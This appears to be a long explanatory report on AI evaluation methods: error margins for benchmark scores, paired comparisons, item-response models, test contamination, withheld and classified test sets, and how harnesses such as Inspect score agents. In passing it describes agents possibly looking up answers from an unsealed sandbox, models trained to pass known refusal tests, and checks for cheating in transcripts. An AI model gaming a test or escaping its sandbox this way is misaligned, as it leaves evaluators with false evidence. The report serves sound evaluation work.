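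Miller, who works at Anthropic, measured the effect on real data from the company's models. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 items. Its correct standard error was 1.88 times the one calculated by treating the items as independent, so the 2,500 items gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05. Testers can correct for this by computing a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation between results within each group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases similarly, by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If so, a reported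 margin of ±2 points should be between ±3.3 and ±5.

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group, and reports can confuse prompts with answers. Kaur found an example in the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The testers collected five answers to each of 328 prompts, for a total of 1,640 answers, and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful answer. Four out of 328 is 1.2 per cent, with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 3.1 per cent. The share of answers that were harmful matters to users, but a reader can't calculate it because the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers. Dividing four by 1,640 would mix prompts with answers and make the model look too safe.

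### Comparing two systems on the same items

Buyers often want to know which of two systems is better. If both have taken the same test, the tester should compare their results item by item. This *paired comparison* removes much of the uncertainty caused by differences in item difficulty, because an item that is hard for one system is usually hard for the other.

Suppose chatbot A passes 910 of 1,000 items and chatbot B passes 890. From the percentages alone, the difference is 2 points with a margin of ±2.6 points, so it could easily be chance. Now suppose the item-level results show that both passed 880 items, both failed 80, A alone passed 30, and B alone passed 10. Because the systems differ on only 40 items, comparing them item by item reduces the margin to ±1.2 points, so A is probably better on questions of this kind.

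For two systems A and B, Miller gives the paired standard error as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B), where SE_A and SE_B are their separate standard errors and *r* is the correlation between their item scores. When both systems tend to score low on the same items and high on the same items, *r* is larger and the error is smaller. Wang estimated the benefit of pairing for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one attempt per problem and no pairing, two models had to differ by about 11 points before the gap was statistically significant. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and adding averaging over many attempts reduced it to between 2 and 4.

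Pairing two systems' results question by question takes almost no extra work, but it requires both systems' results on every question. Outsiders can't do this if a platform publishes only percentages. A platform that keeps its questions secret could still number them and publish whether each system passed or failed each one.

Detecting small differences takes a large test, even with pairing. In one of Miller's examples, a test needs about 970 independent items to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. Changes in rare failures are harder to detect. Kaur calculated that, without pairing, a developer who had halved a failure rate of 1 per cent would need roughly 3,700 prompts for each version of the model to have the same chance of detecting the improvement. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance was about 23 per cent.

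The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the network of government AI institutes, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside testers. It recommends a diverse set of items and says that power analysis can show whether there are enough of them, but it puts the interpretation of results out of scope. The draft guidelines that accompany NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) do include a part on analysing and reporting results.

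### A model of difficulty and ability

Unlike a simple average, a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM) uses other systems' results on the same items to estimate how hard each item is and how able each system is. According to NIST, such models are well established in other fields but uncommon among AI evaluators.

The tester starts with a table of every pass and fail, for every system and item. In the simplest version, each system *i* has an ability θᵢ and each item *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the system passes the item depends on the gap between them:

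chance of a pass = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, it has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. The chance is 88 per cent when ability is two units higher and 27 per cent when it is one unit lower. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, used the same formula in May 2026 to fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks for its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. This method is separate from the one in AI 800-3 and is based on *item response theory*, which psychologists developed to score students and exam questions together. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46, so their intervals overlap.

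The model is called "mixed" because it treats each system's ability as a fixed number to estimate and the item difficulties as random draws from a population, usually one with a bell-shaped distribution. Software finds the abilities, and the spread of difficulties, that best fit the table.

To estimate generalized accuracy, the tester then averages the chance of a pass over the whole distribution of difficulties, including items that nobody has written. Suppose a system has an ability of 3, and difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The system would pass an item of average difficulty about 95 per cent of the time, but its generalized accuracy would be only about 87 per cent. It is lower because very easy items can raise the chance of a pass by at most 5 percentage points, while very hard ones can reduce it almost to zero.

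The statistical model also separates how much questions differ in difficulty from how much answers to the same question vary. NIST compared two reasoning tasks on which a group of AI models averaged roughly 83 per cent. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin task, the AI models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On the fallacy task, the questions were more alike in difficulty, but the AI models answered each one less consistently. Repeating questions would therefore reduce the uncertainty more on the fallacy task, and adding new questions would reduce it more on the penguin task.

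### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried the approach on simulated data and on 22 frontier models' results from three common benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages).

On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar estimates of each model's accuracy but quite different intervals. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy. Among the methods for generalized accuracy, the simple average gave the widest intervals, averaging over repeated trials gave narrower ones, and the GLMM gave the narrowest.

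Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose two models take a 200-item test many times and average 85 and 83 per cent. With enough runs, we can be almost certain that the first model is better on those 200 items. But if its advantage varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95 per cent interval for the difference on similar items runs from about −0.8 to 4.8 points. The first model did better on the benchmark, but a buyer whose questions are different would have only weak evidence for choosing it.

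All three benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, and Wang's data come only from tests of correctness. The statistics apply equally to safety tests, but the gains may be smaller. A GLMM estimates difficulty from items that some systems pass and others fail. If every system passes nearly every safety item, few items provide that information, and any estimate of rare failures depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

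### The assumptions behind the narrower intervals

The GLMM gets its extra precision partly from assumptions. Item difficulties must roughly follow the assumed distribution. In the simple version above, a single number must describe each system's ability, so an item that is hard for one system is hard for all of them. This assumption could be badly wrong if one chatbot is weak on privacy and another on medical advice. Results must also be independent once the model has accounted for ability and difficulty, so groups of related items need an extra term.

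AI data may fit these assumptions less well than exam results do. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers developed the standard tools for tests that give relatively few questions to many people. AI benchmarks usually give far more questions to only a few systems, whose abilities may fall into clusters instead of spreading out smoothly. Wang cites two earlier studies in which item response theory worked poorly on language model data, and suggests that inconsistent answers make it hard to judge any one question.

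Any estimate of generalized accuracy, including a simple average, also assumes that the items are like a random sample from the population of interest. Test sets built by convenience sampling don't meet this assumption, and no formula can correct for that. Readers may overlook the problem when the interval around the estimate is narrow.

A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) lets testers check some of its assumptions and look for unusual questions. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The questions that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for models, or the labels may have been wrong for people too.

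## Open, withheld and classified test data

A confidence interval is of little use if the system has already seen the test questions, because it may be recalling the answers. Testing it on more questions from the same set won't reveal the problem. Test builders therefore have to decide who may see their data. Some publish everything. Others withhold the questions, which are then called *sequestered* data, and a government can go further and classify them as official secrets.

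| | Open | Withheld | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the items? | Anyone | The testing body and whoever supplied the data | Officials with security clearance, and others the government chooses |
| Who can reproduce a score? | Anyone who can run the system | The testing body | The agencies that hold the test |
| Who can train on the answers? | Any developer, even by accident | Nobody outside, unless items leak | Nobody outside, unless items leak |
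| Who can find mistakes? | Anyone | The testing body, its reviewers and the data supplier | Reviewers with clearance |

Secret test questions can leak during testing. If a tester sends the questions to a model on its developer's servers, the developer could record them. Running the model on the tester's own machines avoids this, but then the developer has to give the tester the model.

### How open questions get into training

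Language models learn from large collections of web pages and computer code, so a published test set can end up in the training data by accident. This is called *contamination*. Deleting the original file from the training data doesn't remove every trace of the test, because people copy questions into forum posts, translate them and publish worked solutions.

If a model has memorised a share *c* of the test items and passes all of those, and passes a share *p* of the rest, its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. A model that would pass 70 per cent of unseen items, but has memorised 20 per cent of the test, scores 76 per cent. With 500 items the 95 per cent margin is about ±3.7 points, so the whole interval lies above the true figure of 70. With 10,000 items the margin shrinks to ±0.8 points, but the score is still 6 points too high.

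How much contamination matters depends on the kind of test. It makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous capabilities, which errs on the side of caution, but safer than it is on a test of safeguards. For example, the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench are public, and a developer could train a chatbot to refuse exactly those. If the chatbot then refused them all, a buyer would learn almost nothing about how it responds to the same requests in different words.

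The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. Usually only the developer can do this, and the search will miss translations and paraphrases. Outsiders can instead give the model the first half of a question and see whether it produces the second half word for word, or mentions a detail that appears only in the answer. Some test builders also put a *canary*, a long random string, in every file. A model that can reproduce the canary has almost certainly trained on a copy. But a model may benefit from text that it can't quote, so failing to reproduce the test doesn't prove that the model never trained on it.

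Testers can also write new questions by the same rules as the old ones. If a model scores 76 per cent on the old set and 70 per cent on the new one, it may have seen the old set, or the new questions may be harder. Testing an older model, trained before the old set came out, helps show which, because that model should show a gap only if the new questions are harder. The comparison needs a lot of questions, since even with 500 in each set, the margin of error on that 6-point difference is about ±5.5 points.

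### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the best-known test of whether AI can fix software. It has 500 tasks based on real bugs in open-source programs. The model gets the program's code and a description of the bug, and it succeeds if its fix passes a set of automated tests. The projects' maintainers have already published their own fixes, so the answers may well be in the training data of a model trained on public code.

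In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the auditors found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. They also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

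That percentage applies only to the 138 tasks, which make up 27.6 per cent of the set. OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed, and these are the most likely to have faulty checks, so the rate among the other 362 is probably lower. Still, the audit found at least 82 faulty tasks, or about 16 per cent of the full 500, which is a lot for a test on which developers were competing over a few points.

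Faulty checks and exposure of the test data make each other worse. Suppose a check accepts only a function with a particular name that the description of the fault never mentions. A good programmer who has not seen the original repair will probably fail, while a model that has memorised it will pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory.

OpenAI sells coding models, so it was not a neutral judge of a benchmark that ranked them against competitors' models. But the tasks are open, and anyone who doubts the audit can examine them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

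### Blind runs at NIST

The Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST launched in July 2026, uses withheld data. In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) describes two kinds of participant. A *data provider* supplies a dataset that others can't access, along with a useful task. A *model provider* submits a model. NIST runs the model on data the model's developer has never seen and scores the answers. The data provider learns how leading models do on its own problem without setting up a laboratory, and the model provider can compare its model with others on the same data.

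NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. It plans a public leaderboard that names each model and gives the dataset, task, measure, score and uncertainty. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, results for all submitted systems go on the website with the names of the organisations that submitted them. A developer therefore can't withhold a bad score, as it could with a test it ran itself.

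Developers can still learn something from hidden questions if they can submit repeatedly. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of a model to a test of 1,000 items, each version has a true pass rate of 80 per cent, and their results vary independently. The best of the 20 will score about 82.4 per cent on average, purely by luck. A testing body can limit this by restricting the number of attempts or periodically replacing the items.

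The first three tasks all give the model text and an image and ask for text in return:

| Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control (tiny semiconductor structures that confine single electrons) | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Curating variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

*Mean squared error* is the average of the squared differences between the model's numbers and the correct ones, so one error of 10 counts as much as a hundred errors of 1. A *detection cost function* puts different prices on missing an event and on raising a false alarm. Its usual form is:

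cost = (price of a miss × miss rate × share of images with an event) + (price of a false alarm × false alarm rate × share of images without one)

Suppose that one image in ten shows an emergency, and that a test gives one penalty point for a false alarm and ten for a miss. Model A misses 20 per cent of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of ordinary images, for an average penalty of 0.245 points per image. Model B misses 5 per cent and raises a false alarm on 20 per cent, for an average of 0.23. Model B is better on this measure, although it classifies only 81.5 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 93.5 per cent for model A. The penalties reflect a judgement about what matters, and a fire service might choose different ones from a shopping centre.

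AITE is still small. It launched with results from one model, which NIST identified only as "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025. NIST scheduled the evaluation period to begin in August 2026. The road map has four phases. In the first, NIST accepts a very limited number of additional tests and models while it works out the procedures. It accepts a few more in the second, with a wider variety of tasks, and a large number in the third. The fourth is continuous growth. NIST gives no dates for the phases because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. It eventually wants hundreds of tasks and enough security to handle sensitive operational data.

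NIST warns in its question-and-answer page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, that readers should not expect similar performance on new data or tasks, though it thinks some generalisation may become possible once there are many datasets. The 10,000 genome trials can give a precise error rate for that task, but they can't be used to predict how well the model would read an X-ray.

The three tasks also measure performance, not safety. None of them involves an attacker, a harmful request or a model acting without permission, so a model could rank first on all three and still help someone write malicious software. Accuracy can still matter a great deal to safety, since people could die if a model misses a fire.

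### The precedent in face recognition

NIST has tested face recognition software in much the same way for more than twenty years. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers never see. The photographs show real people, some of them under arrest, so NIST could hardly publish them.

A sister programme covers face analysis, which includes estimating a person's age. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy*, from August 2026, describes the latest results, based on about 11 million photographs from immigration applications, visas, border crossings and US police files. Shops and websites can use such software to let through anyone who appears to be over a cut-off age and ask everyone else for further proof. With a cut-off of 25, Regula's software wrongly let through 12.0 per cent of 20-year-olds. Raising the cut-off to 28 reduced this to 3.1 per cent, but a higher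 cut-off also sends more legitimate customers for extra checks.

Biometric Update also used NIST's figures to make its own ranking, in which every age counted equally. Regula came first overall, but another company's software did particularly well at ages 16 to 20, which might matter more to a seller of alcohol. Outsiders can thus make their own comparisons from a withheld test if the testing body publishes detailed results, but they can't check whether the ages recorded with the photographs are right.

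### What it costs to withhold the questions

NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, has used withheld questions for a subject much closer to safety. The centre recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions the centre developed with Scale AI. The questions are *dual-use*, so the answers could help someone make either a useful material or a harmful one. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop it was important to withhold the data because models overfit to widely distributed tests.

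Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. Typical accuracy was about 50 per cent, and the best model reached about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as possibly dual-use. They did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although the researchers had expected them to. If this finding holds up, it is a useful warning about safeguards. But it depends on how experts rated the risk of each question, and outsiders can't see the questions to check the ratings. If the experts rated ordinary laboratory chemistry as risky, the models may have been right to answer.

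FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, shows how many errors a private test set can contain. Epoch AI commissioned the problems from specialists and keeps most of them private. In June 2026 it released a revision that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, and the hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. Errors can range from an ambiguous phrase to a wrong answer, so some corrections may not have changed any scores. But if 10 out of 100 answers in the answer key are wrong, a mathematician who solves every problem correctly scores 90 per cent, and a reader who sees several models level off at 90 might mistakenly conclude that they had reached the limit of their ability.

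Publication might have exposed the errors sooner, but SWE-bench Verified was open, and its faulty checks still remained in place long enough for the whole industry to compete on them. Publishing a test lets people look for mistakes, but someone still has to do the tedious checking. Private data will have no volunteer reviewers, so the owner needs to pay independent ones, ideally before anyone relies on the scores.

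Outsiders learn even less when the testing body withholds its results as well as its test data. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the centre no longer released its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

### A classified benchmark for cyber capabilities

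In June 2026 the US government began work on a test with a secret threshold as well as secret questions. Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on 2 June, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the country's electronic intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models within 60 days (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NIST has only a consulting role. The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

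The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can work with the government to choose those partners. Under the order, none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or advance approval. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser, as saying that the framework was meant for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

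A voluntary test can miss the models that most need testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies possible gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Developers may still feel pressure to take part. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points to the government's leverage through contracts, research funding and export controls. It also cites reports that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. If so, an open model with the same abilities as a covered one would escape review.

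### What has become public since August

The agencies finished the framework on time but did not publish it. The Next Web reported on 3 August that the benchmark and the threshold were classified, and that the government would share the threshold with developers "as appropriate". The framework itself was unclassified at that point, but a White House official said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

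Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) gives the group's argument that officials now decide whose AI models reach the market and who may use them, without oversight by Congress or outside experts. This is a plaintiff's account, and the order itself gives the government no power to block a release.

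On 30 October the US government withheld all 30 records, totalling 60 pages, on its framework for reviewing AI before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small news site's summary of the government's letter, lists the records, including the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security secrets. This is odd given what the White House had said in August, although officials may have classified the framework later. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite a September agreement with the group.

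Of the 30 records listed, 28 are messages, dated 25 June to 17 September, telling AI laboratories which trusted partners were cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore approving partners before the framework was finished, and at least one model had presumably been judged to be covered. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, citing Bloomberg, reported that senior officials discussed the pre-release tests at a White House meeting in mid-November and that participation was still voluntary.

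### Whether the secrecy is justified

Governments have good reasons to keep test items secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticizes the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A realistic test might also include flaws in software that people still use, and publishing it would reveal those flaws to criminals. Secrecy also protects against contamination.

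She objects that outsiders can't find out what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. The audits of public and private tests suggest that there will be errors. If a classified task asks a model to break into a program and a faulty check rejects an attack that works, the model's score will be too low. If enough tasks have such faults, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and never be reviewed.

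The government could release more without exposing the test items. NIST publishes the tasks, measures and number of trials for AITE but withholds the data. The NSA could probably say how many tasks its benchmark has, what broad skills they cover and how often reviewers found faults. It has a better reason to keep the exact threshold secret, since a developer who wanted to avoid review could aim just below it.

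The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres under contract to the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, with the agencies keeping the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. However, they depend on the government for their contracts, and the public would have to trust their findings. They could still rerun the secret tasks and find the faulty ones, which nobody outside the agencies can do now.

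## How evaluation software turns a test set into a score

A test set, whether open or secret, needs software to give its items to a system and mark the answers. That software has dozens of settings, and a few of them can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models.

The UK AI Security Institute develops *Inspect*, a free harness for running AI tests, with the software group Meridian Labs. Inspect includes more than 200 ready-made tests. The institute says other governments' institutions have adopted it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial.

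### One item, from file to score

A test in Inspect has three parts. The *dataset* holds the items, the *solver* produces an answer to each item, and the *scorer* marks each answer. The solver may send the question to a model and collect the reply, or it may be an agent with tools.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an AI agent can help investigate a break-in. One test item, invented for this example, consists of a file of web server login records, the question "Which address made the most failed login attempts?" and the correct answer, 203.0.113.7.

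Inspect loads the item and copies the file into a *sandbox*, an environment where the agent can run commands without touching the tester's machine. Each item gets a separate sandbox, so anything the agent breaks on one item can't affect the next. Inspect then builds the prompt from the tester's instructions, the question and descriptions of the tools. The model replies with a command, perhaps one that counts failed logins by address. Inspect runs it in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model either issues another command or submits an answer. The tester can cap the number of messages, the time or the cost, in case the agent gets stuck.

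Say the agent misreads the output and submits 198.51.100.4. The tester has allowed three attempts, so the agent counts again and submits "203.0.113.7, with 412 failed attempts". The tester chose a scorer called *includes*, which checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the submission. It does, so the item scores 1.

Either of two settings could have made that score a 0. If the tester had allowed only one attempt, the first answer would have stood. That is arguably a fairer test, since a real investigator isn't told when the first suspect is the wrong one. The tester could also have chosen the *match* scorer, which, according to the institute's *Standard Scorers*, checks that the answer ends with the target. The agent's second submission ends with the word "attempts", so it would fail despite being right, and the agent would have one try left to guess what was wrong. But *includes*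 would wrongly accept 203.0.113.70, because that address contains the text of the correct one.

The sandbox can affect the result too. Inspect's standard container has no internet connection, but if testers supply their own configuration, it replaces the standard one completely. Unless they repeat the line that switches off the network, the agent can go online and perhaps look up the answer. The institute also explains in *Sandboxing*, a chapter of the manual, that this line applies only inside the container. The tools' code runs outside it, so a web search tool will still work.

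Some faults don't trigger an error message. When a command in the standard sandbox produces more than 10 megabytes of output, Inspect keeps only the last part and doesn't report the loss. If a tester's custom tool read the whole login file this way, and the file was larger than 10 megabytes, the agent could get the count wrong because it received only the end of the file.

### From marked items to a percentage

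Inspect logs the input, messages, output and score for every item. People sometimes find a marking mistake weeks later, and the manual's chapter on *Log Files* describes how to correct it. The log records the old score, the new score, who changed it and why, so an outsider with the log can tell whether the change fixed a mistake or was made to get a preferred result.

The percentage depends on which items the software counts. In *Scoring Policy*, the institute describes a four-item test. The model gets one item right and one wrong, the scoring program crashes on the third, and the grader's verdict on the fourth is unreadable. Inspect leaves out the last two and reports an accuracy of 1/2. If an error had instead stopped the model while it was still working on the third item, Inspect would score the unfinished work, provided one option was switched on. If that work was wrong, the item would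 count as incorrect and the accuracy would be 1/3.

Evaluation software normally scores a refusal as zero and keeps the question in the total. If a model refuses 30 of 100 questions about hacking and answers 56 of the other 70 correctly, it scores 56 per cent. Its accuracy on the 70 questions it answered is 80 per cent. A reader worried about dangerous capabilities needs both figures, because the second is probably closer to what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

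Testers who run each item several times must also decide how to combine the results, and the chapter on *Scoring Metrics* lists several rules. Suppose an agent solves an item in three runs out of five:

| Rule | Score for the item |
|---|---|
| Average of the runs | 0.6 |
| Most common result | 1 |
| Best result | 1 |
| At least four successes | 0 |
| Success in all five runs | 0 |

The best result is what matters for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, while a hospital would care more about the last row. If a report gives a percentage without saying which rule produced it, readers can't tell which of these results it represents.

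### Moonshot, Dioptra and the Starter Kit

Singapore's Moonshot does a similar job for people who build products. GovTech's *Open-source Safety Testing Benchmarks and Tools*, from February 2025, describes it as an open-source library of test sets and automated attacks for language models and the applications built on them. The user connects a model or application and picks the tests, and Moonshot returns scores and the replies to the attacks. Some test sets are local, including one of safety questions for Singapore and one that substitutes colloquial words. A chatbot for Singaporeans needs to understand colloquial Singaporean English, which a test set written in California is unlikely to check.

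NIST's Dioptra is closer to a laboratory notebook. The user describes an experiment in a short configuration file, assembling it from plug-in components. Dioptra runs the experiment, records its full history, and saves snapshots of everything involved so that somebody else can repeat it. It isn't limited to language models. In the *Dioptra Test Platform* catalogue entry, NIST says the tool is for developers checking their own models, buyers checking a supplier's models, and auditors checking anyone's models.

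Inspect is under active development, since the examples in its manual include Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The evidence for the other two is weaker. The international network of government AI institutes was still recommending Moonshot in July 2026. Dioptra's catalogue entry lists an update schedule of every three months but dates from September 2024. NIST may well have kept working on the code without updating the catalogue, but a laboratory that plans to rely on Dioptra should check its latest release first.

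The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is written guidance that can be used with any of these programs. The network's guide refers readers to it for practical decisions such as whether to start with a small trial, when to use a language model as grader and which kind of mistake matters more. For example, if a tool that shortlists job applicants picks 30 out of 100 people and includes 9 of the 10 strongest, it has missed one of the strongest and included 21 people who aren't among them. An employer with time for 30 interviews might be happy with that list, but one with time for only 10 would not.

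### Getting the best out of a model

Testers often adjust the prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do, a process called *elicitation*. They might reword an ambiguous instruction, let the model reason for longer or give it a better way of taking notes. Without elicitation, a tester may conclude that a model can't do a task when it only got the format wrong.

Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, conflicts with using the same method for every model. An instruction to answer in one word may suit one model but ruin the results of another that needs to write out its reasoning, so giving both the same prompt can understate the second model's ability. If the tester instead tunes the prompt for each model, the two runs are no longer alike, and if one model gets two weeks of tuning and the other an afternoon, the scores partly reflect the tester's effort.

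Suppose a laboratory tests an AI agent on a set of long puzzles whose rules the agent has to work out (the figures here are invented). The agent solves 60 per cent of the puzzles with the laboratory's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. It solves 90 per cent with a second harness, which uses the developer's own features for managing the model's context, the text available to the model at any moment. The context fills up during a long puzzle and only some of the text can be kept, so good context management probably helps much more here than it would on a list of short questions.

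The 60 per cent is the better score for comparing this agent with a competitor's, provided that both were tested with the same harness. But if the developer's customers can use those features too, the higher score is a better measure of what they could get the agent to do. A government that tested for dangerous capabilities with only the standard harness could badly underestimate what the model can do.

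The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guide of July 2026 says that the marking must be the same for every model, but the prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. Testers should record every change they try, including the ones they abandon.

Testers should also tune on different items from those they use for the final score, or they may end up with a prompt that happens to suit those particular questions. As a starting point, the network suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent of the set for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Splitting a small test set this way makes the score less precise. With 200 items, a score of 80 per cent has a margin of about ±5.5 points, but if only 50 of them are kept for the final run, the margin is ±11.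 The network says that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so the owner of a very large set can keep most of it for the final run.

### Checking the grader

When answers are too varied for a simple text comparison, another language model usually marks them. But if the tester doesn't name a grader, Inspect has the model under test mark its own answers. Testers can block this with a setting described in *Model Grading*, or use a panel of models, where a grade counts only if more than half the panel gives it. Graders often run with some randomness, so a borderline answer can pass in one run and fail in another.

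To find out how good a grader is, people mark a representative sample of the same answers and compare. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are harmful. The grader catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones, which is 40, and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the 950 harmless ones, which is 38. It therefore reports 78 harmful answers, or 7.8 per cent, when the true figure is 5 per cent. In general:

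reported rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

If the developer then halves the number of harmful answers to 25, the same grader reports 5.9 per cent. The chatbot has become twice as safe, but the reported rate has fallen by only about a quarter. A tester who knows the grader's two error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

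For the original chatbot this gives (7.8 − 4) / (80 − 4), or 5 per cent.

The percentage of answers on which a grader agrees with people is a poor guide to how well it grades. The grader in this example agrees with the human markers on 95.2 per cent of answers, but a program that passed every answer would agree on 95 per cent. Inspect can calculate Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The grader's alpha is about 0.6, compared with about 0 for the program that passes every answer.

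Estimating the detection rate takes a lot of human marking when harmful answers are rare. If 5 per cent of answers were harmful, a random sample of 200 would contain about 10 harmful ones. If the grader caught 8 of those, the 95 per cent interval for its detection rate would run from about 49 to 94 per cent, which is too wide for a useful correction.

People also notice faults that the grader was not set up to detect. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes a test of whether language models steer home buyers by race. The alliance used automated scoring, but its staff had to read the raw data to find invented facts and broken prompt templates that the scoring had missed. The alliance also warns that a company may retire the model used as the grader. A tester can then re-score some of the old answers with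 the replacement to check whether it grades more strictly.

### Guidance from NIST and the international network

On 30 January 2026, CAISI released NIST's draft guide to this kind of testing, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). The practices are voluntary, and NIST wrote the guide mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. The network based much of its own guide on the draft. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan and the European Union, but not China.

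| Step | NIST's draft | Network's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Define the objective and choose benchmarks that meet it | The same, and read some of the items |
| Design | Balance comparability, realism, cost and getting the best performance | Mark all models alike, and tune on separate items |
| Write the code | Follow good software practice | Number each version and keep the parts interchangeable |
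| Run | Track results | Start small and keep full logs, including the grader's |
| Debug | Look for common faults | Read transcripts, and check for cheating and badly configured models |
| Analyse | Estimate the uncertainty | Report the uncertainty, but interpretation is out of scope |
| Report | Share details and data, and qualify the claims | Document the settings and changes |

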